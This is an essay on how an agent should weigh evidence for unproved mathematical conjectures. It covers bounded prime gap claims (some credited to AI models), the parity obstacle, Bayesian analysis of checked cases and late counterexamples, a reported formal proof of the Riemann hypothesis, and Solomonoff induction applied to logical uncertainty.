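*Bounded gaps between primes* (Stadlmann, 2026) lowered the bound to 240 on 31 August. Zhang had used estimates that reach further than the older ones but apply only to divisors built from small primes. Maynard and Polymath did not use them. Stadlmann combined both kinds of estimate, which let her work with a pattern of 49 entries. She regards 240 as a proof of concept because computing time and memory, rather than the method itself, kept her from lowering it further.

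Claims of smaller bounds followed within days. MathWorld's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes* lists 236 from Shiva Kintali, 212 from the company Axiom Math and 186 from OpenAI, which credits its proof to its model GPT-6 Astra. Axiom Math and OpenAI each supplied a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but Axiom Math's proof assumes the estimates of how the primes are distributed, and OpenAI's assumes two established estimates from the literature and some numerical bounds that other software checked. As of 7 September, MathWorld reported no known independent verification of either complete result. Su Weijie, the statistician who prompted OpenAI's model, told 韩 that number theorists should have the last word on the technical details. He also mentioned a bound of 188 from Anthropic.

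The lowest claimed bound appears to be in *Prime gaps at most 182* (2026), a manuscript by GPT-6 Astra, prompted by Romyar Sharifi and dated 4 September. In October, Lewulis treated 240 as established and described the bounds below it as claims in preprints. *A generalization of the Dirichlet approximation theorem for affine actions* (2026), a preprint from November, still uses 246. The 246 bound now has its own Lean proof, which Aanegola, Alfarano and colleagues produced with Axiom Math's software and present in *Lean formalization of bounded gaps between primes*. They describe the twin prime conjecture as still open.

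Which of these claims are correct hardly affects an agent's credence in the conjecture. Lowering the bound from 246 to 186 excludes only the possibility that the smallest gap that occurs infinitely often is between 188 and 246. If the agent gave that a 2 per cent chance conditional on the conjecture being false, its credence would rise by about 0.05 percentage points. The bounds mostly measure the strength of the method. For example, Hardy and Littlewood's reasoning predicts infinitely many groups of three primes that span only 6, whereas Lewulis proves a bound of 31,140 and cites a newer preprint that claims 20,370.

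### Why the method stops before 2

Conditional results give much lower values of H. MathWorld reports that Maynard lowered H to 12 by assuming the conjecture about remainders that Goldston's group had used, and that Polymath lowered it to 6 by assuming a stronger version. An agent with credence 0.9 in the stronger version should therefore be at least 90 per cent confident that a gap of 2, 4 or 6 occurs infinitely often.

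Getting from 6 to 2 requires a different kind of idea because of the parity obstacle. These methods are *sieves*, which use information about how often small numbers divide the members of a set. Atle Selberg noticed in the 1940s that this information is almost the same for the set of all numbers and for the set of numbers with an even number of prime factors. A prime has one prime factor, so the second set contains no primes. A proof that uses only this information cannot show that the first set contains primes, because the same argument would then show that the second does too.

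We can mark each number "even" or "odd" according to how many prime factors it has. Twin primes are both marked "odd". A sieve cannot rule out that n and n + 2 have opposite marks at every position that matters, in which case there would be no twin primes there. But with only two marks, at least two of n, n + 2 and n + 6 must share one, and those two differ by 2, 4 or 6. This is why a sieve might be able to prove that there are infinitely many prime gaps of at most 6, but not infinitely many of 2. Su told 韩 that more precise numerical work would not overcome this obstacle.

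Chen Jingrun took a different approach, publishing a proof in 1973 that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is either prime or a product of two primes. His theorem also leaves open whether p + 2 is prime infinitely often.

The obstacle also means that the long wait for a proof should lower an agent's credence in the conjecture very little. Mathematicians' failure to prove it would be evidence against it if they had tools that ought to prove it when it is true, but their main tool could not be expected to do so.

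### A proof in another number system

In September 2019 Will Sawin and Mark Shusterman announced a proof of a twin prime conjecture for polynomials. Quanta Magazine's *Big Question About Primes Proved in Small Number Systems* explains that the coefficients of these polynomials come from a *finite field*, a number system with finitely many elements. In the simplest cases, arithmetic wraps around as on a clock face, so with five elements, 4 + 3 = 2. A polynomial counts as prime if it does not factor into smaller ones. With three elements, for example, x² + x + 2 and x² + 2x + 2 are both prime, and they differ by x.

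Sawin and Shusterman proved, for finite fields that meet a certain size condition, that infinitely many pairs of prime polynomials differ by any given gap, and they proved how often the pairs occur. To deal with parity directly, they treat each polynomial as a point in space, with its coefficients as coordinates, and separate the polynomials with an even number of factors from those with an odd number. They then use geometry to control the boundary between the two groups. Nobody has comparable geometry for the whole numbers, and Maynard told Quanta Magazine that the hope of carrying insights across was "maybe a bit naive".

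Live Science's *Mathematicians Solve 'Twin Prime Conjecture' — In an Alternate Universe* called the result a big new piece of evidence for the original conjecture, but doubted that its method would lead to a proof. The result is certainly a different kind of evidence from another count of twin primes. Hardy and Littlewood assumed that, after allowing for small divisors, two numbers have no further tendency to avoid being prime together. For polynomials, this reasoning gives the right frequency all the way to infinity, whereas a count of whole numbers can only test it up to a finite limit.

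The analogy has limits, however, because Brian Conrad, Keith Conrad and Robert Gross found other questions about prime polynomials over finite fields where the natural version of the Hardy–Littlewood prediction fails. It fails because the parity of the number of factors follows an unexpected pattern. Sawin and Shusterman's theorem should therefore only slightly raise the credence of an agent that already trusted the random model. The theorem should matter more to an agent whose main worry was that the pairs might stop beyond the range computers can check.

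## How far do checked cases support a general mathematical claim?

Computers have checked Goldbach's conjecture for every even number up to 4 × 10^18 without finding an exception. The conjecture is a Π1 sentence, so a single exception would have refuted it. How much these checks should raise an agent's credence depends on where the agent would expect the first counterexample to be if the conjecture were false.

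Let p be the agent's credence before any checks. Let s(N) be the probability that the first N cases contain no counterexample even though the conjecture is false. A true conjecture passes every check, so by Bayes' rule the agent's credence after N successful checks is

p / (p + (1 − p) · s(N))

One agent gives a general claim a prior probability p of 1/2 and thinks that a false claim of this kind fails at random in one case per thousand. The probability s(N) that a false claim passes N checks is then 0.999^N. After 10,000 successful checks, s(N) is about 0.00005 and the agent's credence in the claim is about 0.99995. Every further 693 successes halve the odds against the claim.

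A second agent thinks the first counterexample could easily be very large, so it sets s(N) to 1/log2 N, or roughly one over the number of binary digits in N. After 10^18 successful checks, s(N) is about 1/60 and this agent's credence is 0.984. The agent would have to extend the checks from 10^18 to 10^36 to halve the remaining odds against the claim. A third, even more cautious agent uses 1/log2(log2 N).

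| Successful checks | Random failures, 1 in 1,000 | s(N) = 1/log2 N | s(N) = 1/log2(log2 N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 10^4 | 0.99995 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| 10^9 | almost exactly 1 | 0.968 | 0.83 |
| 10^18 | almost exactly 1 | 0.984 | 0.86 |
| 10^100 | almost exactly 1 | 0.997 | 0.89 |

All three credences approach 1 as N grows, because a false Π1 sentence has a counterexample at some finite number. This doesn't show that a computable agent can manage the same for every true generalisation at once. Even after 10^18 checks, the second agent still gives the claim about a one in 60 chance of being false, and the third about one in seven. Bayes' rule doesn't determine which agent is right, but the history of number theory gives some guidance.

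### Conjectures that failed late

In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, for every n from 2 onwards, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors. (Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three.) Brian Haselgrove proved in 1958 that the conjecture is false, and Minoru Tanaka showed in 1980 that it first fails at n = 906,150,257. The first agent would have given a false claim less than a 1 in 10^390,000 chance of holding for every smaller n, and the second would have given it about 1 in 30.

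Franz Mertens had made a related conjecture in 1897. Each positive integer gets a score of 0 if some prime divides it more than once. Otherwise, it gets +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Mertens conjectured that, for n above 1, the total score of the integers from 1 to n always lies between −√n and √n. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved this in 1985, but their proof doesn't identify a counterexample. Nobody has found one, although searches have reached 10^16.

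Carl Friedrich Gauss estimated the number of primes below x as li(x), the integral of 1/ln t up to x. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and Gauss's estimate is about 78,627 (Datta 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). The estimate is too high everywhere anyone has checked, up to at least 10^19, but Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low for infinitely many x. The smallest numbers at which anyone has shown it to be too low are near 1.4 × 10^316.

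Mathematicians had some warning in each case. In Pólya's conjecture, the lead of the "odd" numbers averages about 0.68√n, but the swings around that average also grow roughly as √n, so the lead never becomes safer as n grows. The same is true of Gauss's estimate. It is too high by about √x/ln x on average, but a formula that Riemann published in 1859 adds wave-like terms of about the same size, and enough of these waves sometimes line up to cancel the excess.

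Mathematicians had a more specific reason to doubt Pólya's and Mertens' conjectures. In 1942 Albert Ingham showed that either one would imply exact equations between the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are points in the complex plane that govern how the primes are distributed. Nobody knew of any reason for such equations to hold. In 1963 Gerhard Neubauer found that a stronger version of Mertens' conjecture, with √n/2 in place of √n, fails a little below 8 billion. Few experts can have been surprised when Odlyzko and te Riele disproved Mertens' conjecture itself.

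Coin tossing is a poor guide to when Mertens' conjecture first fails. If the scores were random, his bound would have about a one in five chance of failing at any given n, and it would have failed almost at once. The actual totals vary much less than random ones would, so the conjecture, though false, holds for much longer than the random model predicts.

Checks of running totals also provide less evidence than the same number of independent checks would, because the total up to n + 1 is almost the same as the total up to n. Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak calculated in 1994, assuming the Riemann hypothesis and a further conjecture about the zeros, that Gauss's estimate is too low for about one x in 4 million, measured on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the interval from 1 to 10^19 is only 44 units long. For claims like these, an s(N) like the second agent's seems much more sensible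 than the first's.

Goldbach's conjecture is different because larger even numbers can generally be written as a sum of two primes in more ways. There are 6 ways for 100, 127 for 10,000 and 38,807 for 10 million. For an even number near 4 × 10^18, the corrected random model predicts at least 1.4 × 10^15 ways. Under this model, the chance that random variation would reduce such a large count to zero is negligible, and it gets smaller for larger numbers. As with twin primes, any remaining doubt about the conjecture therefore has to be doubt about the model.

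### Are the checked numbers a fair sample?

The philosopher Alan Baker argued in *Is There a Problem of Induction for Mathematics?* (2007) that checked cases do little, and should do little, to raise mathematicians' confidence in Goldbach's conjecture. However far the checks go, almost all numbers lie beyond them, so every number checked is "minuscule" compared with the rest.

In terms of the formula, Baker's worry is that s(N) stays close to 1. But the checks would give no support only if s(N) were exactly 1, which means the agent was certain beforehand that any counterexample lies beyond N. Such an agent would have had no reason to run them. So the argument can justify being as wary as the third agent, or warier, but it can't justify ignoring the checks. Baker's argument is more convincing about further checks. Extending them from 10^18 to 10^19 takes nine times as many checks as all the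 earlier ones together, and it raises the second agent's credence by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, replies that Baker's objection has force only if there is some reason to think small numbers are unrepresentative, and whether there is depends on the problem. If he learned that the largest possible value of some simple quantity for networks with n points was n − 1 for every n up to 10, he might well be convinced that it was always n − 1, because anything more complicated would probably have shown up already. For a problem about primes, he would want to check much larger numbers.

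James Franklin and Alexander Paseau also resist the sceptical conclusion. Franklin, in *Non-deductive Logic in Mathematics* (2013), holds that evidence can support a mathematical conjecture in the same way as it supports a scientific hypothesis, because the support is a matter of logic in both cases. On this view, a sceptic about Goldbach's conjecture needs to explain why a biased sample is worse in arithmetic than in physics, where the sample is also biased because every experiment was done in the past. In *Arithmetic, Enumerative Induction and Size Bias* (2021), Paseau accepts that the small size of the checked numbers may be the best reason to distrust them as evidence, but he distinguishes several versions of this objection and raises challenges for all of them. One difficulty for the objection is that every number has finitely many numbers below it and infinitely many above it, so if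 that alone made a sample worthless, no amount of computing could help.

Both replies seem right to me, but they show only that a sample isn't disqualified just because its numbers are small. Pólya's conjecture shows that the size of the numbers sometimes matters a great deal, so the agent still has to look at the particular problem. For Goldbach's conjecture, the small numbers are the hardest cases because they have the fewest ways to be a sum of two primes.

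### Why some successes count for more

In *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954), Pólya described how such evidence works. Suppose A implies B, and B turns out to be true. A becomes much more credible if B was very improbable in itself, but only a little more credible if B was quite probable anyway. Gowers points out that both patterns follow from Bayes' rule, with "in itself" meaning "if A is false". Likewise, the value of testing the cone formula depended on how likely a wrong formula was to pass.

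The same check can therefore be stronger evidence for one person than for another. Gowers imagines someone with no mathematical experience who learns that 10 million is a sum of two primes. This person may think that large primes are hard to find and be quite impressed. A mathematician learns almost nothing from the check, because they know primes are common enough for 10 million to be a sum of two primes whether or not Goldbach's conjecture is true.

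The number of ways is a much better test. Gowers considers three findings about the even numbers up to 10^10:

- Every one of them is a sum of two primes. This helps somewhat, but mathematicians know of other claims whose first counterexample is very large, and they can explain why.
- The large ones are sums of two primes in many ways. A counterexample would now need a conspiracy, in which subtracting any smaller prime from some huge number always left a number with factors.
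- The number of ways is close to what the random model predicts. For example, multiples of 3 have about twice as many ways as other numbers. An explanation of a counterexample would also have to account for the model working so well before that point.

The last finding supports the random model, which also makes predictions about many other things, including twin primes. Pólya described a third pattern that covers this kind of connection, in which A becomes more credible if it is analogous to B and B is true. He suggested that A and B might both follow from a more general statement. A general statement has more ways to fail, so it gains more credibility when its predictions succeed.

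Gowers then asks where the probabilities in Bayes' rule come from, and what they mean when a conjecture is already true or false. He answers that mathematicians are really judging whether a *reason* exists. He proposes a "no-miracle principle", that an apparent miracle in mathematics always has a reason. A large even number that is not a sum of two primes would be such a miracle. Being almost certain of Goldbach's conjecture then means thinking that miracles of this type very rarely have reasons.

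He gives an example where this kind of judgement goes wrong:

e^(π√163) = 262537412640768743.99999999999925...

The first twelve decimal places of e^(π√163) are all nines, so someone who calculated only those would naturally conclude that the number was an integer. It isn't, but advanced number theory explains why it comes so close. Gowers is less worried about being misled by the digits of π, which show no bias in the first 62.8 trillion places. A bias that begins only after trillions of digits seems to him much harder to explain than a run of nines that eventually stops.

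This helps explain why experts hold the credences they do, but I don't think it removes the need for a prior. To say that miracles "of this type" rarely happen, the agent has to choose a type, and the choice changes the answer. A person who knows that 163 has special properties will put e^(π√163) in a different class from someone who doesn't. Gowers sees a related problem with artificial hypotheses. "Goldbach's conjecture holds up to 10^19 and then fails" fits all the checks so far, but he would dismiss it as unnatural. His main test of naturalness is whether a statement can be stated without arbitrary constants such as 10^19.

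### A recent test: the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis says that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from a known series of "trivial" ones. Guy Robin showed in 1984 that it holds exactly when, for every n above 5,040, the sum of n's divisors is less than about 1.781 × n × ln ln n. The hypothesis is therefore equivalent to a Π1 sentence, and a single such n that breaks this inequality would refute it. Computers have found no exception to the hypothesis among the zeros with imaginary part up to about 3 × 10^12.

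The experts disagreed about how reassuring this was. Gowers relates that Enrico Bombieri thought any counterexample would probably lie near an unusually high peak of the zeta function, and such peaks are rare. Bombieri was encouraged that Odlyzko had searched where a counterexample was more likely, including 175 million consecutive zeros near the 10^20th, and found none. Odlyzko stayed agnostic. He had concluded from his data that the function settles into its long-run behaviour very slowly, so even these zeros do not represent what happens much higher up.

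Gowers, who called himself "very much a non-expert" on the question, gave the hypothesis at least a 90 per cent chance in 2023. Computers had by then checked about the first 1.2 × 10^13 zeros. That many checked cases would raise the second agent's probability from 1/2 to 0.98 and the third's from 1/2 to about 0.84. Odlyzko's point about slow behaviour is a reason to move towards the third agent's figure, while the proofs of similar hypotheses for other zeta functions are a reason for more confidence.

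If the proof that Levent Alpöge announced in November 2026 is correct, the mathematicians who were confident in the hypothesis were right. This one case is weak evidence about whose method of judging conjectures is better, because someone who gave the hypothesis a probability of 0.9 would have assigned only 1.8 times as much probability to the correct answer as someone who gave it 0.5.

The checks of the proof are much stronger evidence. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean. On 21 November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from the communities of Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, expressed "full confidence" that the proof is correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and checking programs written in different programming languages had accepted it. Rubinstein, whose 1994 calculation had assumed the hypothesis, ran his own checks at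 the University of Waterloo. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that these found no errors and that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein reported the next day that six checkers had accepted it. He is writing an account that people can read, but his 265-page draft of 22 November still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. So the formal proof has passed every reported check, but mathematicians are still working out why it works. Techno-Science reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute will award its $1 million prize for a solution only after publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

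### Why not be certain?

James Maynard gave his "98 or 99 percent" before most of these checks were done. In the news report, which Off the Kuff reproduces in *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, other researchers were still examining the code. Some caution was reasonable, since every year people claim to have proved the hypothesis and almost all of them are wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*).

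The Lean and Mathlib communities had already confirmed that the code proves the real hypothesis when Hindustan Times reported that nobody outside the team had done so. They used Mathlib's own version of the statement, which experts had vetted, and two separate tools showed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.

The checking software could still contain a mistake. Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, though different programs are unlikely to share one. If two checkers each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a particular faulty proof, and their errors were independent, the chance of both accepting it would be 1 in a million. But if there were a 1 in 10,000 chance that both had the same flaw and accepted the proof because of it, adding more checkers with that flaw could not bring the risk below 1 in 10,000.

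Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Those proofs assume set theory, so they are only as trustworthy as set theory. By Gödel's theorem, set theory can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Very few mathematicians worry about this, but an agent whose credence in set theory is slightly below 1 has no proof that would force it to raise it to 1. An agent that hasn't run the checks itself also has to trust the people who report them.

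This leaves little doubt about the proof, and there should be even less about the hypothesis, which could be true even if the proof were wrong. Suppose an agent gives the proof a probability of 0.98, Maynard's lower figure, and would give the hypothesis Gowers's 0.9 if the proof failed. Its credence in the hypothesis is then 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.998.

A proof by another route would help guard against errors that the checkers might share. Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete one on the same day as Alpöge, after almost 12 years of work without AI. His former adviser Brian Conrad called it credible and without major gaps. Mathematicians are still reading the draft, which is 900 pages long according to Understanding AI. If the proof is correct, a bug in Lean would no longer be a reason to doubt the Riemann hypothesis.

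## What happens when Solomonoff induction is applied to mathematics?

Gowers dismisses hypotheses that contain arbitrary constants such as 10^19, but he doesn't say how much to penalize them. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published a prior that quantifies this penalty. It applies to sequences of bits, and each extra bit in the program that produces a sequence halves that program's weight. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) credits Leonid Levin with making the definitions rigorous around 1970.

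### Random programs

Take a universal computer, which can run any program, and toss a coin to choose each bit of its program. The computer prints bits as it goes and can't erase them. The *universal prior* M gives a string x the probability that the output begins with x. A particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L), so

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

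Each p here stops at the last bit that the computer has to read before it finishes printing x. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x). (Some programs print x and then nothing more, so the probabilities of 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1.)

M's main strength is a property called *dominance*. Let μ be any computable way of giving probabilities to sequences, and suppose that c bits of instructions make the computer turn the remaining coin tosses into a random sample from μ. The coin tosses begin with those instructions with probability 2^(−c). Therefore, for every x,

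M(x) ≥ 2^(−c) · μ(x)

A predictor's *log loss* on a bit is −log2 of the probability it gave to the bit that appeared. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 1 if it was 1/2, and about 3.3 if it was 1/10. The probabilities of successive bits multiply, so their losses add up, and M's total loss on x is −log2 M(x). By dominance, this exceeds μ's total loss by at most c bits, however long the sequence is.

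For example, let bit n show whether n is prime, and suppose that a 300-bit program prints this sequence by trial division. M's total loss then never exceeds 300 bits, so M can give the correct answer a probability of 1/2 or less at most 300 times. An agent that gives each n a credence of 1/ln n loses about 400,000 bits over the first million numbers. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives a similar bound on the total probability that M puts on wrong bits. Here the bound is 300 × ln 2, or about 208.

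### A short description of the halting problem

We can apply M to mathematics by listing every sentence of arithmetic in order of length and setting bit n to 1 if sentence n is true. No program prints this sequence, so the bound for computable sequences doesn't apply. But M does surprisingly well on a simpler sequence that no program can print either.

If we number all computer programs, we can define a sequence whose nth bit records whether program n ever halts. This sequence contains the answer to Goldbach's conjecture. One program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not a sum of two primes and halts if it finds one, so the conjecture is true exactly when that program runs forever. Every Π1 sentence has a corresponding program that runs forever exactly when the sentence is true.

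If we know that exactly k of the first n programs halt, we can run all n side by side until k have stopped, and then we know that the others never will. The numbers n and k take about log2 n bits each, so we can describe which of the n programs halt in about 2 log2 n bits plus a program of fixed length. For the first million programs, that is 40 bits plus the fixed program, instead of a million bits. *Kolmogorov complexity and instance complexity of recursively enumerable sets* gives this bound, in a discussion of work by Barzdin, for every set whose members a program can list. The theorems of Peano arithmetic are such a set.

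M's random bits include the right n and k with a small but definite probability. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* bounds M from below by keeping only the shortest program in the sum. Doing the same here shows that M's total loss on the first n halting answers is at most about 2 log2 n bits plus a constant, with a few more bits to mark where one number ends and the other begins. For 10^18 programs this is about 120 bits plus the constant, so M would very rarely be badly wrong, even though no program can solve the halting problem.

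This assumes that someone reveals each answer after M predicts it. If a program runs forever and nobody can prove that it does, nobody can reveal the answer.

Even with the answers, a bounded agent could not make these predictions. Unpacking the short description means waiting for the slowest of the k programs to halt, and that wait grows faster than any computable function of n. *On Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (2008) describes listable sets whose first n bits have descriptions of logarithmic length, but for any computable time limit, a description that unpacks in time must have a length proportional to n.

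An argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that M is not computable. Given any program that predicts bits, we can build a sequence by running the program and, at each step, choosing a bit to which it gave a probability of at most 1/2. The program's loss is at least one bit at every step, so its total loss grows without limit. But the sequence is computable, so M's total loss on it is bounded. The program's predictions must therefore differ from M's.

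A computer can approach M(x) from below by running more programs for longer. But a prediction is a ratio of two such values, and Sterkenburg points out that later estimates of the ratio may be worse than earlier ones. An agent that needs a credence today must decide when to stop. If it uses a computable rule, its predictions are computable too, and Putnam's construction produces a sequence that it never learns.

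The halting answers include whether Peano arithmetic proves the twin prime conjecture, but they don't directly include whether the conjecture is true, because it is a Π2 sentence. The counting trick fails for truth in general because no program lists the true sentences of arithmetic. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) mentions a sequence that holds the same information as the halting answers but packs it as densely as possible. Each bit of that sequence can be expressed by a fairly short sentence of arithmetic, so M's loss on the full list of truths must grow at least as fast as some power of n.

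Wei Dai raises a related problem in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*. Suppose aliens bring a device that they say recognises every true sentence of some formal language. A person might think their claim unlikely but possible. A prior whose hypotheses are all written in that language has to give the claim probability 0, because by Tarski's theorem the language can't define its own truths. A commenter replied that M could still learn to use a device that solved the halting problem, because "predict that a program won't halt if the device indicates that it won't" is a computable rule.

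### Bits that stand for sentences

Halting answers come in numerical order in this example, but mathematicians find theorems in no particular order. Demski argued in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) that this is one of two reasons M is unsuitable as a prior over mathematics.

His other reason is that M's definition doesn't treat the bits as sentences. Suppose "31 is prime" is sentence 500 and "31 is not prime" is sentence 2,000. An agent that accepts sentence 500 conditions M on bit 500 being 1. This removes the programs that print 0 there, but some of the remaining programs print 1 at place 2,000, so the agent still gives some probability to "31 is not prime". Demski wanted every consequence of the accepted sentences to have probability 1 and everything inconsistent with them to have probability 0.

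M's programs must print their bits in order. A program that searches for proofs may settle sentence 40 long before sentence 7, and if it never settles sentence 7, it will wait there forever. So M's programs cannot express "print whatever follows from these axioms", which is the obvious hypothesis for a mathematician to consider.

Demski's first step was to let programs print pairs, each made up of a place and a bit, in any order. The pair (40, 1) says that sentence 40 is true. But the same program may later print (40, 0), and he considered three ways to handle this:

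- **M′1** keeps the earliest pair, so sentence 40 stays true.
- **M′2** discards the whole program as soon as it contradicts itself.
- **M′3** keeps the latest pair, so sentence 40 becomes false. If the program changes its answer forever, it contributes nothing at that place.

Each of these priors dominates the one before it, and M′1 dominates M. A program for M already prints in order, so it can serve as a program for M′1. Adding a filter that blocks any second answer for the same place turns a program for M′1 into one for M′2. M′3 can imitate discarding a program by having it print contradictory bits at every place forever. Demski conjectured that each step makes the prior strictly more powerful. But no program can approximate M′3, even in the limit.

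M′2 seems the best suited to logic. If a program prints the consequences of inconsistent axioms, it will eventually print a contradiction and be excluded. But a program in M′2 can still mark two sentences true and their conjunction false, because the sentences' positions are only three different numbers. Demski therefore treated all three variants as predictors of bit sequences. He instead built his prior for mathematics by drawing random sentences and keeping only those consistent with the ones already drawn.

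### Where M expects the first counterexample

For a Π1 sentence such as Goldbach's conjecture, an agent can avoid these problems by recording only the checks, with a 1 for each success. M then determines how late a false generalisation is likely to fail, which is what the three agents with different s(N) disagreed about.

Let K(n) be the length of the shortest program that prints n and marks its own end. Rathmanner and Hutter report that after n successes and no failures, M assigns a probability of 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, to failure in the next case. This probability is higher after 1,000,000 successes than after 982,093, because the round number has a shorter description. Both probabilities are tiny, and the sum of the failure probabilities over all n is finite, so M soon assigns a probability close to 1 to success in the next case.

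Confidence in the generalisation itself grows much more slowly. The doubt that remains after N checks is roughly proportional to the sum of 2^(−K(n)) over every n from N onwards. This sum includes terms for enormous numbers with short descriptions, such as 10^(10^100). Suppose, for illustration, that a 10-bit program prints ones forever and a 40-bit program prints ones up to place 10^(10^100) and then a zero. Until the checks reach that place, the odds against the generalisation can't fall much below 2^(−30), or about one in a billion.

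Bauwens (2013), *Prefix and plain Kolmogorov complexity characterizations of 2-randomness*, gives a fact that makes this precise. For any computable series of non-negative terms with a finite sum, the sum of the terms from N onwards is at most a constant times the sum of 2^(−K(n)) from N onwards. Let f be any computable function that decreases to zero. The differences f(n) − f(n + 1) from N onwards add up to f(N), so M's remaining doubt is at least a constant times f(N). Repeating the argument with √f shows that the doubt eventually exceeds f(N) by any factor we like.

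M's doubt therefore falls more slowly than any computable function that decreases to zero, including the third agent's 1/log2(log2 N). The number of checks needed to reduce the doubt to one in ten, one in a hundred, one in a thousand and so on grows faster than any computable function.

This caution is more reasonable than it looks. Pólya's conjecture first fails at 906,150,257, which seems an arbitrary number, but a short program can find it by searching for the first counterexample. The same is true of every short false Π1 sentence, however large its first counterexample is. An agent that knows only that a conjecture is short and has passed N checks should probably expect a few such conjectures to fail very late.

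But a string of ones leaves out the best evidence for Goldbach's conjecture, which is the number of ways to write each even number as a sum of two primes. An agent that recorded those counts would give M much more to learn from.

### The 2018 proposal and its retraction

LessWrong member cousin_it (2018) argued in *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)* that Demski's objections might not matter in practice. M is a probability distribution over whole sequences, so an agent can condition it on bit 7 without knowing bits 1 to 6. In cousin_it's proposal, the agent would search through all proofs in Peano arithmetic in order of length. It would condition M on bit N being 1 whenever it proved sentence N, and on bit N being 0 whenever it refuted sentence N.

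Every theorem would then reach probability 1 when its proof appeared. The hope was that M would reach that probability much sooner by learning patterns from examples, such as that B is provable whenever A and "A implies B" are. Nobody would then have to build logic into the prior.

Vanessa Kosoy asked which theorem supported this. She knew of a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, which shows that a version of M learns to predict a regular part of a sequence even when the rest is irregular. But that result doesn't cover every relationship between bits. Suppose a computable rule makes two future bits equal. M will predict the later bit correctly after seeing everything before it, but as far as Kosoy knew, nobody had proved that M gives the two bits the same probability beforehand. An agent needs these probabilities to match if it is to give equal credence to two unproven but equivalent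 sentences.

cousin_it agreed and retracted the claim. He had assumed that if a hypothesis starts with positive probability and the data always fit it, its probability must rise to 1. He gave a simple counterexample with a prior split equally between two hypotheses:

- Every even-numbered bit is 0, and the odd-numbered bits are random.
- Every odd-numbered bit is 0, and the even-numbered bits are random.

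If this prior sees only zeros, each odd-numbered zero favours the second hypothesis by a factor of 2, and each even-numbered zero favours the first by the same factor. The probability that all even-numbered bits are 0 therefore alternates between 1/2 and 1/3 forever, although every bit is consistent with it. cousin_it would have been surprised if M behaved like this with computable hypotheses, but he couldn't prove that it doesn't.

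Scott Garrabrant described how a similar failure could last. Suppose the even-numbered bits are all 1, the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern, and we add to M a hypothesis that predicts the odd-numbered bits correctly. It gains a factor of 2 over coin tossing on each odd-numbered bit. If it assigns 90 per cent probability to an even-numbered bit being 0, it loses a factor of 10, which it regains within four odd-numbered bits. It can therefore keep making the same mistake, and M's predictions will keep following it. Garrabrant added that this is a problem for Bayesian updating only when the prior assigns probability 0 to the real world. Mathematics seems to be such a case, since no program predicts all of it.

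I think Wei Dai's objection is the most damaging, because it applies even if M learns every pattern as hoped. A short program could search all proofs up to a length of 10^100, then print 1 for each sentence it has proved, 0 for each it has refuted, and a random bit for the rest. This program fits every theorem the agent will ever feed to M, and it is hard to think of a comparably short program that does as well, apart from versions with a different limit. M would soon put almost all its weight on such programs.

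For the twin prime conjecture, such a program gives a probability close to 1 if there is a proof within the limit, close to 0 if there is a refutation, and 1/2 otherwise. Nobody can run the search to find out which value it gives. The counts of twin primes and the success of Hardy and Littlewood's formula would not change the 1/2, because the agent conditions only on sentences with proofs or refutations, and the program is never wrong on those. Wei Dai considered conditioning on a human mathematician's probability estimates instead, but he expected M to just pick out a program that imitates that person.

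### Computable substitutes

cousin_it's answer to the slowness of M was to approximate it. This conflicts with the usual defence of another weakness, which is that M depends on the choice of universal computer. A different computer can make a different program short. One perverse design has a very short instruction that prints 0 at the twin prime conjecture's place in the list, and M then starts with a low credence in the conjecture. Defenders reply that any two versions of M dominate each other, so as data accumulate, their predictions almost surely converge.

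Computable approximations lose this guarantee. By Putnam's argument, each of them gives probability 0 to some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different sequences. The convergence theorem requires two priors to agree on what has probability 0. Without that agreement, they may make different predictions forever, and shared evidence can drive them to maximal disagreement. For instance, an agent that drops slow programs may treat a pattern as noise, while an agent with a longer time limit learns it perfectly.

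A defender of M can rely on convergence only if her prior is one that nobody can compute. If she relies on an approximation instead, the effects of her arbitrary initial choices may never disappear. It is hard to see what would make M the real prior, and the approximation only a way of reporting it, for a person or computer that can act only on the approximation. Convergence wouldn't help much with an open conjecture anyway, because the bit that gives its truth value may never arrive.

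A *speed prior* gives slow programs less weight. In the version that cousin_it suggested, a program's penalty is its length plus the logarithm of its running time. Searching every possible proof of up to L bits takes about 2^L steps, so the search adds about L bits to the penalty, as much as writing out the longest of those proofs. Wei Dai's program would have a penalty of roughly 10^100 bits and lose almost all its weight.

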